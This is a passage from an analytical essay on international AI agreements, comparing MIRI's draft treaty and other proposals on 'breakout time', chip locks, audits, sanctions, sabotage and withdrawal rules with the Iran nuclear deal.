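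The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. If he is right, few violations would be decisive and a slow audit would usually be enough. A comment under the same post makes almost the opposite objection, that millions of systems at the level of top experts couldn't work for years without producing superintelligence long before 2040. The pause devices are supposed to prevent this by restricting training, but agents could still look for better methods in small experiments.

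Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued most about open research. One critic expects researchers who publish freely to find a learning method so efficient that it runs on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless as a safeguard. This critic would restrict publication and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the laboratories' safety arguments, but was open to a stricter version if governments wanted one. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still know the method and could each run it in secret.

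An efficient method shortens the breakout time on hidden chips whether or not anyone publishes it, but publication at least lets both sides know that their limits are out of date. Plan A tries to slow such discoveries, and in the scenario most progress comes from additional chips. A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff also worked on the scenario, prefers to restrict the chip supply heavily and let methods improve slowly, and guesses that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting chips would also lengthen the breakout time, which Plan A's new data centres shorten.

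### A limit chosen by breakout time

The negotiators of the Iran agreement first chose a breakout time and then worked out the limits. A proposal that appeared online shortly before the September 2026 summit would do the same for AI. It would permit a system only if a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to build a dangerous one. A system counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without people or enable someone to carry out a biological attack. The target includes a margin for error, on the reasoning that it is better to aim for three years and end up with one than to aim for one year and end up with four months.

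Today's systems would already be over this limit, since the proposal puts full self-improvement only one to two years away. The proposal suggests deleting the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion can't move the starting point back further than the best open models, which anyone can download and which the proposal estimates are six to eight months behind today's leading systems. Adding the two ranges gives 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone might not put full self-improvement even two years away.

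In practice it would probably gain less. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, and a company that has trained a model once knows how to do it again. If it keeps its chips, repeating the run might take three months. Taking away chips is more reliable. Under Gan's assumption, a violator with a quarter of the chips needs twice as long.

The proposal would also let the overseeing authority lower the limit. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority could order the best permitted model deleted and fall back to the previous one. This would keep the limit up to date, which a fixed audit schedule can't do. But governments would have to give up models that their economies already used, possibly because of a discovery by an outsider.

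MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sets numerical limits that inspectors can check. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into them. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limits also imply a breakout time, or how long a violator would need to exceed them.

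That figure holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency has improved threefold a year. If that continues, then after two years the small cluster could match today's 10²⁴ run in under three months. If research went ten times faster, those two years of improvement would take about ten weeks. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

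Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running under supervision, even though getting rid of them and their supply chain might raise the breakout time to a decade or more. They think good monitoring makes such a costly step unnecessary. They wrote this in 2025, when it wasn't obvious that existing models could advance AI research much merely by running. That view is harder to defend now that Anthropic has estimated that Claude led 26% of its research work in August 2026. Their draft limits training strictly but has much weaker controls on what permitted models do, and they warn that monitoring the models' activity gets harder as the models become more capable.

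### Whether anyone can measure it

A breakout time depends on the speed of research and the distance to a decisive level. Surveys and experiments give a rough idea of the speed, but the distance is guesswork because nobody has defined that level. Even for a fixed distance of one year, the estimates discussed earlier range from four weeks to two years, a factor of more than 20. The proposal's margin, from three years down to one, covers an error of a factor of three. If a three-year estimate were too long by a factor of 20, the violator would need only about eight weeks.

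A direct test would be to give a team of experts the permitted models and a fixed number of chips for a month, under supervision, and see how much progress they made. This would measure the initial speed of research but not how much it increased later, and the team would be doing the forbidden research.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines what should have to happen before an AI agreement relaxes its limits, and finds that conditions that capture the real risk are usually hard to verify. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger that found similar doubts about red lines for automated research. One researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion.

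Negotiators can use estimates of breakout time to choose a treaty's limits, but the treaty can't limit breakout time directly. Even in Iran's case, where the physics was well understood, inspectors checked the number of centrifuges and the amount of enriched uranium. An AI treaty could cap chips, training runs and the number of agents, leave a much larger margin than the JCPOA did, and require the parties to re-estimate breakout time every few months.

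### Making research wait

A slow audit does little harm if the work is paused until the audit ends. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies work partly in this way. Auditors inside a laboratory pick a piece of research, such as a new training recipe, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, without letting them use AI to work out their answers. For each important part, at least one of these people must be able to explain what it does and why they chose it. If nobody can, the laboratory must stop developing it and pause the release of everything that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. The same restrictions apply if the meeting doesn't take place on time, and they stay in force during an appeal.

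A laboratory has a reason to cooperate here because stalling loses it time, whereas stalling an ordinary audit gains time for its project. The questions also suit a ban on automated research, because agents can produce results much faster than people can learn to explain them.

If a quarter of the laboratory's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. If the auditors spread them over three months, they find the first failure after about three weeks on average. If only one piece in 20 would fail, finding the first failure takes about 15 weeks at the same rate.

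However, auditors never look at most of the work, and the research continues by default unless an audit finds a problem. If the breakout time is short, a treaty instead needs all research to stop at each checkpoint until auditors approve it. A laboratory that works for P weeks and then waits L weeks for review loses L/(P + L) of its time. With 13 weeks of work and a four-week review, the loss is 24%. If research runs at ten times the ordinary pace and a checkpoint follows each year's worth of ordinary progress, the laboratory works for about five weeks and waits for four, losing 44%.

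A violator would ignore the checkpoint and carry on, unless its chips stopped working. Scher and colleagues suggest that manufacturers build a lock into every new AI chip, so that it runs only as long as several countries keep approving it, though they leave this proposal out of their draft. Each approval might last two weeks. The chip would check the countries' digital signatures on the next approval and shut down if any was missing.

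Such permissions could work in two ways. If the chips stop after each period until auditors have reviewed it, a violator can break the limits for at most P weeks, however long the review takes. If the chips keep running during the review and stop only when the laboratory fails it or the review is late, a violator can break the limits for P + L weeks, but honest laboratories lose no time. The table assumes that the review takes four weeks and that the auditors recognise the violation.

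| Breakout time | Length of a permission | During the review | Time that honest laboratories lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | under 22 weeks | chips keep running | none |
| 6 weeks | under 2 weeks | chips keep running | none |
| 3 weeks | under 3 weeks | chips stop | more than 57% |

Even daily audits would fail in the six-week case if governments then needed two weeks to respond. Renewable permissions remove that response time because the chips stop if nobody signs a renewal. No government has to decide to stop them, and they stop during an unresolved dispute just as they would after a finding of a violation.

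No chip today has such a lock. Scher and colleagues, citing an older estimate, expect it would take two to five years to develop chip controls secure enough for use between states. They hope engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one to two years, if the parties already knew where the chips were. Hidden chips would keep running, as would any chips whose locks the violator had broken.

The locks would also give each party a lot of power over the others. A government could refuse to sign because of a trade dispute and switch off AI services that the other country's hospitals rely on. Restricting the locks to research clusters would limit the damage, but then a violator could move its agents to the clusters that serve customers.

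### What follows detection

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *Foreign Affairs* that detection doesn't deter a violator unless the other side's response leaves the violator worse off. Iran's case supports his argument, since governments knew about its violations for years before they acted.

MIRI's draft treaty sets short deadlines for responding to a complaint. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and it must open a suspect site within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection. If the Council decides at once, the process takes about six days, compared with up to 24 under the JCPOA. But the Council decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself or a finding against it. If one of them is the violator, the other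 would probably have to act alone, which the draft allows when there is credible evidence.

A country can restart its own research programme without anyone's consent. It might do so in days if it has kept its staff and chips together, though Gan also considers a delay of two months. But restarting doesn't stop the violator, and a new training run may take three months. A violator working at ten times the ordinary pace makes ten weeks of ordinary progress for every week the other side waits. The threat to restart therefore works best if the violator is far weaker or the violation is found early.

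Sanctions are slower. UN sanctions on Iran could return 30 days after a formal complaint. At that speed, a five-week breakout would have to be detected within five days for sanctions to begin before it ended. An embargo on new chips would punish a failed breakout, but it would hardly interrupt one in progress because the chips already in the violator's data centres would keep running for a few years.

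Sabotage can take effect within hours if a government has prepared it. The draft by Scher and colleagues openly allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, because they think deterrence works better if everyone knows what to expect. Chips are easier to find and disable when they are collected at declared sites. The precedents are again attacks on Iran. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many centrifuges there in 2010, and in June 2025 the United States launched air strikes nine days after Israel began its own.

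Threats of sabotage work only if a government can see its rival's progress early. Once the rival has trained a decisive model and copied it, destroying the data centre achieves little. The government must find the right site during the training run, which could last as little as nine days, and be sure enough of a violation to risk war with a nuclear power. Acting on a false alarm could be catastrophic. If the rival is using hidden chips, the government may not know of any site to attack.

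The parties can avoid most of these problems by agreeing to automatic halts. These include expiring permissions and the devices in Plan A. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. The parties have to install any such mechanism before a violation, and it has to withstand the violator's attempts to disable it. To limit the harm from a false alarm, the first halt could last a day and cover only the cluster in question.

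| Response | Time until it takes effect | Time left to detect a five-week breakout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting one's own programme | days to two months | four weeks at most, possibly none | the violator keeps going |
| Sanctions | 30 days at best | 5 days | installed chips keep running |
| Prepared sabotage | hours to days | about four weeks | useless once copies of the model exist; could start a war |
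| Automatic halt with two-week permissions | up to two weeks | three weeks or more | no such chips yet; misses hidden ones |

Only the halt and sabotage would reliably stop a violator within weeks, and sabotage could start a war. An agreement with a short breakout time therefore needs a halt that the parties have accepted in advance. Until secure locks exist, the nearest substitute is to put the chips where others can reach them. Plan A does this, and Scher and colleagues mention moving important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy the hardware.

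### Leaving the agreement

A country could also respond to a violation by withdrawing, but treaties make that slow. START required six months' notice, its successor New START required three, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. MIRI's draft would require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

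Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement that includes China and the NATO members. The concern is that an outsider could acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest builder so far completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories behind. This reasoning assumes ordinary research speeds. If research ran ten times faster, a violator would make more than three years of ordinary progress in four months, and five years in START's six-month notice period.

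Long notice periods protect the remaining parties only if the departing country complies until the end. A country planning a breakout has no reason to announce it. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It took the notice back before the period ended, then withdrew in 2003. As Finke notes, the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal, but that hasn't brought North Korea back into compliance.

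The victim of a violation shouldn't have to wait out a notice period either. An agreement could let a country suspend its own limits as soon as a joint body confirms a violation, or as soon as the other side misses a deadline for admitting inspectors. The country could then restart its programme within days. A government that wanted to leave anyway would have a reason to invent a violation, so both sides would need to be able to check easily whether a deadline had been missed.
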